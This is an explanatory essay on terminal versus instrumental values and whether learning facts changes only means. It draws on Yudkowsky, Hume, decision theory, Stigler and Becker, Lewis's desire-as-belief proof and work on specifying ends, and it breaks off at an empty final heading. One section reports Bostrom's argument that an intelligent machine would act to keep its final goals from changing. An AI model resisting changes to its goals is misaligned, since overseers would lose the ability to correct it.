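# Terminal and Instrumental Values, and Whether New Information Changes Only the Instrumental Ones

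## What is the difference between a terminal and an instrumental value?

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants because they believe it leads to something else they want. Philosophers have drawn this distinction since ancient Greece under several pairs of names, including ends and means, final and instrumental goods, and intrinsic and extrinsic value. The psychologist Milton Rokeach used "terminal" and "instrumental" for a different contrast. Ethicists and psychologists have long asked how learning more about the world affects what people want. One long-standing answer is that it changes their instrumental values but not their terminal ones.

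Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates the distinction with an errand. Someone wants chocolate, which the supermarket sells. He can drive there if he gets into his car, and he can get into the car if he has his keys, so he puts the keys in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so he takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

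One piece of news has ended his wish for the keys, the car and the drive, but he wants chocolate as much as before. The keys, the car and the drive were instrumental values, and each mattered only because it led to the next step. Eating chocolate, the last step, is the terminal value. He wanted to get into his car only to get chocolate, so he would not have ripped the door off with a steam shovel to get in. The keys, the car and the chocolate are also not three separate goods. According to a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, anyone who adds up the instrumental values in such a chain may count the same value twice.

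The difference is easy to miss in everyday English because we use "want" for both kinds of value. Someone might say "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin," but they would immediately stop wanting to give her penicillin if they learned that it would kill her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the traditional argument that every chain of instrumental values must end somewhere. If we ask why it is good to help people in need, the answer may be that their needs get met. If we ask why that is good, the answer may be that it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that it just is good, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from this last thing. Monroe Beardsley argued instead that all value is extrinsic, and John Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another,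 so no timeless list of ends is possible. Dewey's objection is the harder one for the psychology of wanting. A man who eats chocolate for pleasure on Sunday may eat it on Monday to stay awake on a night shift. "Terminal" therefore describes how a particular person wants a thing at a particular time, not a fixed class of objects.

### A test, and how it misleads

The entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, tests whether a value is intrinsic by asking whether a person would go on valuing the thing "even if it were to cause nothing else". Money fails this test because most people would stop caring about banknotes if hyperinflation became so severe that nobody would take them. A wonderful experience seems valuable even if it leads to nothing further, since it would be odd to ask someone who had just had one what they got out of it.

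Yudkowsky's penicillin case shows how easily a test like this goes wrong. Suppose that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her brother would weep, but he would not give her the penicillin. He wants her to live for her own sake, but he also wants the Earth to go on existing, and here the second want outweighs the first. A crude reading of the test would wrongly class her life as only an instrumental value to him, because his choice now depends on the consequences of her survival.

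The mistake is to confuse wanting something for its own sake with wanting it whatever the consequences. In the test, people imagine the thing they want without its consequences, but the black hole adds one. He would still want her to recover if nothing else, good or bad, followed from it.

People can fool themselves even when they apply the test correctly. Greenberg imagines someone wondering whether he values a huge pile of gold coins in itself. He remembers to rule out using it to buy a pirate ship or make himself king, but still unconsciously assumes he could melt the coins down into a statue of himself, so what he values is the statue. Coren (2023), in *Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are*, thinks carelessness is not the only problem. He splits the test into two steps, first removing every good consequence and then seeing whether what remains is still good. He argues that human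 beings find the test astonishingly hard to complete because the conditions for carrying out the first step work against carrying out the second. Friendship illustrates the difficulty. Without the comfort, conversation, help and fun, it is hard to say whether what remains is a friendship at all, let alone one worth having.

So the test can help identify a person's ends, but it measures them poorly. Greenberg used it in a survey of 60 possible intrinsic values. In his American sample, 74 percent counted their own happiness as an intrinsic value, and 49 percent counted people in general suffering less. He had tried to screen out respondents who misunderstood the idea, but he still told his audience to treat the results very cautiously.

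### For its own sake, by its own nature, without conditions

The term "intrinsic value" is also ambiguous. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, pointed out that philosophers had conflated two distinctions. The first is about how people value things, and it separates ends, which they value for their own sake, from means, which they value for the sake of something else. The second is about where value comes from, and it separates intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, from extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source.

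Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who long for one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, and they might list it with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted, so they seem to want it at least partly for its own sake. But the coat's value depends on how human bodies respond to cold, what furs cost and what they symbolise, so it would be absurd to say that the coat is valuable by its own nature.

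In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) accepts the two contrasts but finds gaps in both. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone valued it, so a thing can be useful without being valued as useful. A miser loves money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it buys. In another example, Rudolph treasures his wedding ring because of his marriage. He values the ring for its connection to the marriage, not for its own sake and not (or not only) for its effects.

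Rudolph's attitude is hard to fit into any simple account of what facts can change. If he learned that the ring in his drawer was a jeweller's replacement, he might stop caring about it, even though he would have learned nothing new about what it could do for him.

Some philosophers go further than Langton and say that an object can be good as an end because of its history. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker replies that Kagan's explanation undermines his own example. Kagan thinks the pen is good as an end because it was once so useful, but it was useful because of the value of what it brought about. Its goodness therefore depends on the goodness of something else, and on the usual accounts, something good as an end does not depend on other goods in that way. Tucker would call the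 pen's value sentimental. The argument seems right about goodness, but it does not settle what people want, since a collector can be as unreasonable as Langton's miser and want the pen for its own sake.

Kant held that everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but that happiness is good only when accompanied by a good will, roughly the character of a person who does what is right because it is right. A contented villain's happiness is therefore not good. Langton takes Kant to show that people can value something as an end without its being good unconditionally, or even good at all. She also borrows from Jonathan Dancy a way to tell a condition from a source. Some jokes are funny only when the person they are about is in the room, but nobody would say that this person is the source of the funniness. Wants can also depend on conditions. A woman may enjoy an old friend's company for its own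 sake, but only as long as the friend enjoys hers. If she learned that the friend had been humouring her for years, she might no longer want the friend's company, but it would not follow that she had been using the friend as a means to anything.

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. It isn't necessarily good by its nature, and the person wouldn't necessarily want it in all circumstances.

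### Wanting one thing in both ways

Many of the things people care about most are both ends and means. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon distinguishes harmless pleasures, which people value only for themselves, from thinking, seeing and being healthy, which they value both for themselves and for their results.

People can value the same thing both for itself and for what it leads to. One person might say that health is good in itself, and another that healthy people are happier, but most people would probably give both answers. Knowledge is similar. Greenberg describes someone who wants to understand the world deeply and tries to become a tenured professor in order to do so. Understanding is the end for that person, while for a student cramming for a licensing exam it is mostly a means, though she may come to like the subject. When Greenberg surveyed people in effective altruism, a movement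 that tries to work out how to do the most good, 42 percent said they valued continuing to learn in itself, though presumably they also had uses for what they learned.

When someone values an activity both for its own sake and as a means to something else, it is hard to tell which value has changed if they start to want it less. Suppose a runner learns that her training will do nothing to prevent the heart disease that is common in her family. She may then want to run less because she has lost one of her reasons, but she could still enjoy running for its own sake as much as she did before.

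### The stability claim

The stability claim is the view that new information, even over a long time, changes only or mainly instrumental values. A commenter in an online discussion about changing one's mind wrote in passing, "one's fundamental (terminal) values I would expect to be pretty stable". The commenter added that instrumental values are more fluid because they also depend on a person's information about the facts. Someone objected that nobody can be rational and also hold their ends immune to rational argument. The reply was that any argument for an end has to assume some other values.

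The discussion began with how values are likely to change, but within a few comments it had moved to what reason can require of them. These are different claims, and people often combine them with a third, about what "terminal" and "instrumental" mean.

On the definitional version, the stability claim is true by definition, because whatever changes with a belief about consequences counts as instrumental. Yudkowsky puts this more precisely, writing that instrumental values follow beliefs about the facts "given a fixed utility function", which in the expected-utility model of choice means given fixed terminal values. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, for example, its instrumental value to him would drop from high to low. Because the model assumes that terminal values are fixed, it can't show that they are fixed in people. No observation could refute the definitional version.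 It would fail only if the definition were faulty, as it would be if someone clearly wanted a thing for itself and yet that want clearly depended on a belief about what the thing leads to.

According to the rational version, learning a fact may cause someone to change an end, but no fact can rationally require them to. A single counterexample would refute this. It would have to be a fact such that anyone who learned it and kept the old end would be making a mistake in reasoning, even if they drew all the right conclusions about means.

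The empirical version is a prediction that people's terminal values don't change when they learn new information. Evidence that people started or stopped wanting something for its own sake because of what they learned would refute it, as long as no new belief about consequences explained the change.

One version can fail while another holds. Suppose a man with no concern for animals watches a documentary about slaughterhouses and comes to care about animals for their own sake. That would count against the empirical version, but the rational version might survive, since perhaps nothing in the film obliged him to care. A defender of stability could also reply that he must have cared about suffering all along and had only now learned where it was happening. That may be true, but a defender who would give this reply whatever the evidence is no longer making a prediction, because the reply makes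 stability true by definition.

Greenberg thinks intrinsic values "really do change through reflection", but his own history shows how hard it is to tell a change in values from a change in self-understanding. After reading philosophy, he decided that everything he valued for the world at large came down to happiness and the absence of suffering. He later concluded that he had "mis-modeled" himself, and that he also cared about people believing true things and about not doing great harm while trying to help. By his account, he had been wrong about what his ends were, and the ends themselves may not have changed. Other cases are harder to classify, because a person can also work out a vague end, such as a good life, in more detail.

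### What depends on it

In the twentieth century, the philosopher Charles Stevenson made a version of this question central to the study of moral argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he distinguished disagreement in belief, where two people's beliefs cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where their wishes cannot both be satisfied. A union and a company arguing over wages usually disagree in both ways. They dispute how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company could pay and still make a profit, and they also want different outcomes. Research could settle the figures, but Stevenson said the ethical issue would remain unresolved if the two sides agreed on every relevant fact and still had different aims. He concluded that reason may be unable to settle some moral disputes. Yale apparently denied him tenure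 in the 1940s because of this conclusion.

Stevenson's "attitudes" are a broader category than terminal values, since a person can favour a wage rise purely as a means. But in his thought experiment, people agree on all the facts, including what leads to what, so mistakes about means cannot explain why their attitudes still differ. They must differ in their ends, or in how much weight they give to ends they share. More information could close that gap only if the stability claim is false.

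It is often hard to tell in advance whether a dispute is about terminal or instrumental values. Yudkowsky uses the example of gun control. One side believes a ban would reduce crime, and the other believes it would increase it. To that extent, they agree that crime is bad and need better evidence, yet each side tends to conclude that its opponents are sociopaths. Most people want less crime for the sake of human lives and happiness, so reducing crime is itself an instrumental value for them. Opponents of a ban may also value freedom, either as an end or as a means to something else. By contrast, Yudkowsky doubts that the argument over female circumcision is really about how best to achieve a shared aim of treating women fairly.

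The same uncertainty applies to education. An economics course might persuade a student that a higher minimum wage helps the poor, or that it hurts them, and she may change her vote as a result. It is less clear whether the course can also change how much she cares about the poor. If the empirical version is true, teachers who present facts can expect to change their students' plans and the policies they support, but not their terminal values. If it is false, a syllabus can change students' terminal values too, even if no one intended it to.

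## Why would new information change only instrumental values?

A student who learns facts about the minimum wage finds out what effects a higher wage would have. Those facts matter to her only if she already cares about one of those effects, such as the change in poor people's incomes. The Scottish philosopher David Hume developed this idea into an argument in the eighteenth century, and it is still the main reason people give for the stability claim. Economists and decision theorists have since built models that separate beliefs from wants in much the same way.

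### Hume's argument

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reasoning either works out abstract relations, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects from experience. Arithmetic alone doesn't motivate anyone. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone to learn what sum will pay the debt, so the arithmetic matters to him only because of what paying that sum will do.

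Knowing causes and effects does not move anyone by itself either. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we think will cause that thing. But if a driver cares about neither a road nor the town it leads to, learning that the road goes there cannot make her care about either. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

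He also argued that reason cannot find fault with a passion. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but Hume thought that a passion represents nothing, and that being angry is in this respect like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. We call passions unreasonable when they rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist or lead us to choose means that won't work, but in both cases the mistake is in the belief. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it once someone convinces him that it isn't. Hume thought that reason could not condemn a preference with no false belief behind it, even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

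Hume later gave the better-known version of the argument in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, where he imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but if we ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, but then he could not say why he wants pleasure. Either way, his reasons end in something he wants for its own sake, and Hume thought that this last want came from feeling and did not depend on the intellect.

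The chain shows that at any given moment people want some things for no further reason, but not that they will want the same things next year. A man who has no reason for loving the sea may also stop loving it for no reason. Hume thought that facts could produce new feelings. He wrote that we cannot judge a killing until we know who attacked whom, but that once we know everything relevant, we feel "a new sentiment of blame or approbation". That sentiment may come from a concern for humanity that we already had. Still, his argument is about what reasoning can do alone, not what people will feel after learning something, so it supports the rational version of the stability claim much better than the empirical version.

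Sinhababu (2009), a modern defender of Hume, makes a similar allowance in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. He holds that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises, but he agrees with Hume that vivid images can also strengthen desires, at least for the moment. He retells Hume's story about the Athenian leader Themistocles, who had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states. The Athenians let him explain it only to Aristides, whom they trusted. Aristides reported that the plan would be very advantageous but terribly unjust, and the Athenians rejected it unanimously. Hume thought they did so because "advantage" was too general an idea to stir anyone, not because they had a passion for justice. Sinhababu suggests that the vote might have gone differently if they had been able to picture the burning ships and the raids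 to follow. If vividness does affect desire in this way, two lectures that present the same facts could leave an audience wanting something to different degrees.

Hume's opponents reject the claim that a belief can produce a new desire only by drawing on an existing one. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, a guide to the literature, describes rationalists who accept that intentional action requires a desire but hold that some beliefs can produce that desire directly. For example, a woman who comes to believe she is morally obligated to give $200 to Oxfam may want to give it because of that belief.

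A follower of Hume would answer that the woman must already have wanted to do whatever she was obliged to do, and has now found out that this includes giving $200. But he could say this about anyone. Several critics have complained that the theory is true only if "desire" means any state of mind that can move a person to act, in which case it is hardly worth stating. Sinhababu replies that desires do more than move people to act. They also make people pleased when the thing they want becomes more likely and disappointed or anxious when it becomes less likely, and they draw people's attention to anything connected with it. If the woman had never felt any of this about doing her duty, it would be hard to claim that she already wanted to do it. This makes the dispute partly about human psychology, which suits Sinhababu, because he defends the theory as a truth about human beings and not about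 every possible agent.

### The expected-utility model

Decision theorists give beliefs and wants separate places in a formula. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = sum over all outcomes O of U(O) × P(O|A)

U(O) is the utility of outcome O, a number for how much the person wants it, and P(O|A) is the probability of O if the person does A. To find an action's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A rational person picks the action with the highest expected utility.

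*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* applies the formula to the brother with the penicillin. He gives his sister's survival a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living if he gives her penicillin and a 0.3 chance if he doesn't. The expected utility of giving it is (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9, and the expected utility of withholding it is (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.3, so he gives it to her.

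Now suppose a test shows that she is dangerously allergic to penicillin. Her chance of surviving if she takes it drops to 0.1, while her chance without it is still 0.3. The expected utility of giving her the drug is now 0.1, so he should withhold it. Compared with no treatment, the drug's instrumental value has fallen from 0.6 to −0.2, although her survival is still worth 1 to him and her death 0.

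Yudkowsky points out that the formula contains no instrumental values, since actions lead straight to outcomes. Instrumental values appear only when we fill in the steps between. If getting a prescription usually leads to getting penicillin, the brother can save himself some calculation by treating the prescription as worth having. He should drop this shortcut whenever the usual connection fails, for example if the pharmacy has run out of penicillin.

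The model has a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence but none for changing U. As Dietrich and List (2011) observe, standard models of rational choice do not include genuine preference change. So the model cannot show that people's ends are fixed.

We also could not confirm from someone's behavior that U is fixed. Suppose the brother had never heard about the allergy but had come to hate his sister, so that her death was worth 1 to him and her survival 0. With the original probabilities, giving her penicillin would have an expected utility of 0.1 and withholding it 0.7, so he would withhold it, as he did after the test. An observer who saw only that he withheld the penicillin could not tell whether his beliefs or his ends had changed.

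A defender could say that the fixed U is a standard for rational people and isn't meant to describe real ones. But the defender would then need a separate argument that rational people keep their ends, because the formula does not contain one.

### Stable tastes in economics

Economists traditionally stopped arguing when they reached a difference in tastes, and left the rest to psychologists or anthropologists. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no arguing about tastes"), proposed that they should never stop there. In their view, people don't argue about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The usual explanation is that tastes are beyond rational persuasion. If tastes are stable and shared, economists should explain a change in behaviour by looking for a change in prices or incomes.

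This sounds hopeless as an account of music. The more good music people hear, the more of it many of them want, and the economist Alfred Marshall had treated this as a change in taste. Stigler and Becker said that what people want is not the concert ticket or the recording but "music appreciation", which they produce for themselves out of listening time and skill. Listening builds up skill, so the same hour produces more appreciation later on. In their model, the price of a unit of appreciation is

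w/MP − A

where w is the value of an hour of the listener's time, MP is the extra appreciation that another hour of listening produces, and A is the value of the time she will save later because listening now makes her more skilled.

Suppose her time is worth $20 an hour, and ignore A for the moment. As a beginner, she gets half a unit of appreciation from an hour of string quartets, so a unit costs her $40. After some years, she gets two units from an hour, so a unit costs her $10. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, and her taste for it may not have changed. She may not spend more time listening, since each hour now gives her more appreciation.

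They explained heroin use in the opposite way. Using heroin makes future euphoria harder to produce. If users' demand for euphoria does not fall much as a result, they will take increasing amounts of heroin while getting less euphoria.

The part of the paper closest to the stability claim is about advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker replied that it changes what buyers know, or think they know, about what a product will do for them. People who learn from an advertisement that some berries contain vitamin C may start buying them to prevent scurvy, but they already wanted to avoid scurvy. Similarly, a buyer who learns from an advertisement that a piece of jewellery carries prestige may want it because she already wanted prestige.

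Stigler and Becker did not prove that tastes never change. They said that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and that economists should judge it by how useful it is. They even called it trivial in one sense, since it merely tells economists to apply standard economic reasoning as widely as they can. This is good advice, because anyone can explain any change in behaviour by saying that tastes have changed, but it only tells economists which explanations to try first.

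The obvious objection is that the theory redescribes changes in taste instead of ruling them out. Callahan's (2001) *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which shares its title with Stigler and Becker's paper, points out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would normally say his tastes had changed. The music example has the same problem. If a student finds quartets dull, takes a course and comes to love them, Stigler and Becker would say that she wanted music appreciation just as much when she was bored, but that listening gave her too little of it for the time it took. We could equally say that she has come to want to hear quartets for their own sake. Both descriptions fit the fact that she now listens more. Stigler and Becker insisted that their approach was more than a change of language, and it does yield its own predictions, such as that firms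 may gain more from advertising when competition is fiercer. But those predictions concern what people buy, and the student could buy the same recordings under either description.

The philosopher Richard Bradley has examined how much the assumption of fixed tastes can explain. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, takes the thesis to be that people maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes, and that this gives a general framework for explaining behaviour. He compares it with three formal models of how preferences change. Suppose a man stops going to his favourite restaurant:

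- In classical conditioning, he has acquired new information, such as that the chef has left. His fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed.
- In Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, his prior beliefs can shift as well. He may have become less confident that the kitchen is clean without learning any definite fact about it. His fundamental desires still stay fixed.
- In generalised conditioning, his fundamental desires can also change. He may no longer care much about good food.

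Someone who accepts the stability claim can use classical and Jeffrey conditioning but must hold that people never or hardly ever need generalised conditioning. The mathematics is no evidence for this, since decision theorists can define all three kinds of conditioning. Bradley had already moved away from the idea that preferences are just intrinsic desires plus information. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) treats changing one's preferences as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind.

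### Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

A bolder objection to Hume is that wanting something just is believing it to be good. If so, evidence about what is good could change people's ends the way evidence about the weather changes their forecasts, and the rational version of the stability claim would be false. Lewis (1999) tried to show in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, that the simplest form of this idea is incoherent.

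Lewis starts from a case that his opponents might use, in which a belief seems to overrule your desires. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your affable, fair-minded old friend, and Meane is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you acted on a cold one. You wanted to hire the best candidate, but without the enthusiasm you felt about having Neiss as a colleague.

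His opponent could go further and say that the cold desire is just the belief. Lewis made this precise as the desire-as-belief thesis, the thesis that the strength of a rational person's desire for something equals the probability she gives to its being good. If you are 50 percent sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, your desire for that has strength 0.5.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give a short version of Lewis's proof, which is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that Meane will get the job and, independently, a 50 percent chance that this would be good. That makes four equally likely possibilities:

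1. Meane gets the job, and it is good for Meane to get it.
2. Meane gets the job, and it is not good.
3. Meane does not get the job, but it would have been good.
4. Meane does not get the job, and it would not have been good.

A colleague who knows everything tells you only that possibility 1 is false. You now give each of the others a probability of one third. Meane's getting the job is good only in possibility 3, so by the thesis you should desire it to degree one third. Then you hear that Meane has the job. This leaves only possibility 2, in which Meane's getting the job isn't good, so by the thesis your desire for it should fall to zero.

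But in standard decision theory, learning that something is true cannot change how desirable it is. When you work out how desirable it is for Meane to get the job, you weight each way it could happen by how likely it would be if Meane did get the job. Learning that Meane has got it doesn't change those weights. Your desire must therefore both stay at one third and fall to zero. Lewis blamed this contradiction on the desire-as-belief thesis.

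If Lewis is right, a desire cannot simply be a degree of belief in a fixed proposition about what is good. This rules out one way evidence might change people's ends, but there may be others. For example, believing that something is good might still cause people to desire it, or usually accompany that desire.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept the proof but point out that it requires "it is good for Meane to get the job" to have a fixed meaning. On some theories of ethics, the meaning isn't fixed. If calling something good is a way of saying that I approve of it, or that it meets my standards, then what the sentence means depends on my state of mind and may change with it, so the contradiction need not arise.

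Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy a victory. It also makes moral disagreement puzzling. If you say that the appointment is good and I say that it isn't, each of us has reported only whether we approve of it, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit answer that people may assume that their minds work alike, so a difference in approval is a sign that one of them has gone wrong, which gives them something to discuss. That seems fair, but it offers little to anyone who hoped that facts about the good could correct people's ends. If "good" means "approved of by me", my belief that something is good is a belief about my own attitudes, and I have to look at what I already favour to check it.

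Bradley and List object to a different step, Lewis's assumption that learning that something is true never changes how much a person desires it. They think this is plausible only if we can learn nothing about what is good from facts about what happens. A decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres but good at the high jump, for example, would prefer the standards of athletic excellence to favour jumpers. If she learned that she was going to run a fast 100 metres after all, she might prefer them to favour sprinters. A fact about her performance would then change which standards she wants to be true, so we should expect learning such facts to change some of her desires.

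They also show that the desire-as-belief thesis can be consistent with Lewis's assumption. They separate plain facts, such as who gets the job, from evaluative facts about what is good, and suppose that a person treats the two as independent. No number of plain facts will then change her beliefs about what is good, and the contradiction disappears. Her desires are beliefs about the good, as Hume's opponents wanted, but plain facts still cannot change her desires for fully described outcomes. Those desires would change only if she learned something about what is good or came to see plain facts as evidence about it. Whether information can change ends therefore depends partly on whether there is evaluative information to learn.

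Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggests that Lewis's opponents never needed the thesis he refuted. A 90 percent chance of finding a coin is more likely to be good than a 50 percent chance of saving a life, but nobody should want it more. Broome proposes instead that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, which depends on both how good they might be and how likely they are to be good. This is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it. A later paper, *Desire Expectation Invariance*, defends a similar thesis.

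Other philosophers have questioned the proof or how widely it applies. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that the proof rests on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) presents a stronger version of the result but also some ways for an anti-Humean to escape it, including the claim that it applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents. That is a serious limitation here, because we are asking what happens to real people when they learn things, and few of us have exact degrees of desire for anything.

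### A reason to protect one's ends

A more recent argument comes from artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks what goals an intelligent machine would be likely to pursue whatever its final goals were, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. One of his answers is that it would try to keep its final goals unchanged. The machine is more likely to achieve a goal in the future if it still has that goal then, so it has a reason now to prevent its final goals from changing. Bostrom adds that this applies only to final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals in light of new information.

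This idea is different from the stability claim, though the two sound similar. Suppose someone who cares about animals for their own sake is offered a year's work on a cattle ranch. She suspects that by the end she would no longer care about them and would stop helping them. That gives her a reason to turn the job down, but only because she thinks the experience could change her ends. If information and experience could never change her ends, she would have no need to protect them.

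The reason is also instrumental, so other considerations can outweigh it, and Bostrom lists several. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or it might already have the goal of becoming more compassionate. He thinks people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. Someone who decides to have a child may not particularly like children but may expect to love this one for its own sake. People can protect their ends only from changes they foresee, and a student seldom knows in advance which book will change what she cares about.

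Derek Parfit's work suggests a deeper objection. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. The goal-preservation argument implies that he has a reason to guard this indifference, because without it he would accept pain on other days to spare himself on Tuesdays. Parfit thought the indifference was irrational, and if he was right, the man has a reason to give it up that does not depend on anything he now wants. Bostrom takes no side on this. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, and the man could have plenty of that. Bostrom can therefore predict what a capable planner would do, but he leaves open whether a fully rational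 one would keep such an end.

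## Can people reason about their ends?

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what promotes our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor deliberates about how to heal his patient, not whether to. This sounds like Hume's claim that reason only serves the passions. But some twentieth-century philosophers thought Aristotle had left more room for reasoning about ends than this remark suggests, and others described kinds of reasoning that neither he nor Hume had discussed.

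### Working out what an end consists in

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle's phrase for what promotes an end covers both causes and constituents of that end. A drug, for example, causes pain relief. A constituent counts in itself as achieving all or part of the end, as a swim in the sea can be part of a good holiday without causing one. Looking for constituents is called specification, and Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) had already argued that deliberation includes it.

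Suppose a biology student wants a good career. She can't look for means yet, because she doesn't know what a good career would be. An adviser can tell her which exams lead to medical school but not whether medicine would be a good career. She first thinks a good career is a well-paid one. Then she thinks of an uncle who got rich selling insurance, and realizes she envies his house but not his career. She does envy an old teacher who got better at a difficult job every year and whose pupils still write to him. So she considers whether a good career means getting steadily better at difficult work that helps people she meets. That would rule out the research laboratory she had been planning to join. She spends a week with a hospital doctor, sees how much of the day is spent on paperwork, and decides on physiotherapy.

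Her vague end of having a good career has become a definite one, doing skilled, helpful work. She now wants to do that work for its own sake, because for her it is what having a good career means, rather than a way to get one later. We could call this a new terminal value or a clearer version of the old one, but she will now turn down jobs she would have accepted a year ago.

Some of the facts that helped change her mind were not about consequences. The paperwork was part of the doctor's job rather than a result of it. This poses a difficulty for the definitional version of the stability claim, which counts a want as instrumental if it changes with beliefs about consequences. A defender could count the parts of an end as means to it, but then much of what people want for its own sake would count as instrumental.

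Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, denies that we can reason about our final ends by specifying them. Someone who wants exercise can deliberate about whether to run two miles or use an exercise bicycle without asking whether to exercise at all. That seems right about exercise, because the person already knows what exercise is and can tell that using the bicycle counts. The student, however, could not have told whether she had a good career until she worked out what she meant by one.

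It is also unclear whether specification is reasoning. Kolnai himself thought it "shot through with arbitrariness". Sarah Broadie, a scholar of Aristotle, argued that a definite end can't follow logically from a vague one. Adding facts or truths of logic doesn't make it follow, and adding a premise about what the end consists in only raises the question of where that premise came from.

Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, answers that the premise can come from experience. He imagines wanting an entertaining evening when a mime troupe is in town. A friend tells him that the performers imitate inanimate objects, which doesn't settle whether they are entertaining, but he can find out by going to see them. This answer works well for an evening out, though it is less helpful to the student, who can try physiotherapy for a week before choosing it but can't try a whole career.

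### Making ends fit together

Her other ends can also help her decide. She wants to live near her father, who is ill, and to have her evenings free to sing in a choir. Both wishes count in favour of a career without night shifts, though neither implies that she should be a physiotherapist.

Henry Richardson made this kind of fit central to his account. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he asks how people can specify an end without being arbitrary, and proposes that they choose the specification that best fits all their other ends. In *Specifying ends* (1994), a chapter of his book on the subject, he presents specification as an alternative both to deducing conclusions from rules and to finding means. In another chapter, *Practical coherence* (1994), he argues that our commitments can support one another, rather than all resting on one or two self-evident principles, and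 that some of the firmest may be quite specific.

On this view, a person starts with several ends, adjusts one to fit the others, and may come to hold a new one. Garver, who reviewed the book, gives the example of a person who wants national security and, through reflection, comes to choose courageous deeds for their own sake. He also describes someone who sets out to become a doctor but finds law school more attractive the more she sees of medicine. Her case is harder to classify, since she may have wanted both careers for the same further reason. Courage is a better candidate for a new terminal value, as long as the person would still value it in a fight that made nobody safer.

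Richardson knew that people might doubt whether anyone deliberates about ultimate ends. In *Ultimate ends* (1994), he replies with two long examples, which he describes as exercises in writing fiction. Invented examples can show that such reasoning makes sense, but not how often people do it.

The philosopher Michael Smith thinks people can acquire entirely new ends by making their desires more coherent. As Hills (2008) explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Smith started from Bernard Williams's account of deliberation and added the task of making our desires systematically justifiable. Suppose a woman wants her sick neighbour to recover, a refugee family in her town to find a home, and flood victims abroad to have enough food. She wants each for its own sake. She then notices that a more general desire, that nobody should suffer, would explain and justify all three. In Smith's view,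 she can make her desires more rational by adding it.

If she comes to want suffering to end everywhere, she has a new terminal value, because she doesn't want this as a means to her neighbour's recovery. The new desire may also lead her to care about prisoners, who had never concerned her before.

But she could instead have made her desires coherent by deciding that she cares only about people who live near her, and no longer caring about the flood victims. Coherence alone doesn't determine which she should do. Smith made the stronger claim that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances, which Williams had denied. It is hard to see why they would, since a cruel person's desires can be as coherent as a kind person's. Hills rejects an earlier step, arguing that rational deliberation need not include making one's desires systematic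 at all. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith again asks whether reason can criticise intrinsic desires.

### Learning from experience what is worth wanting

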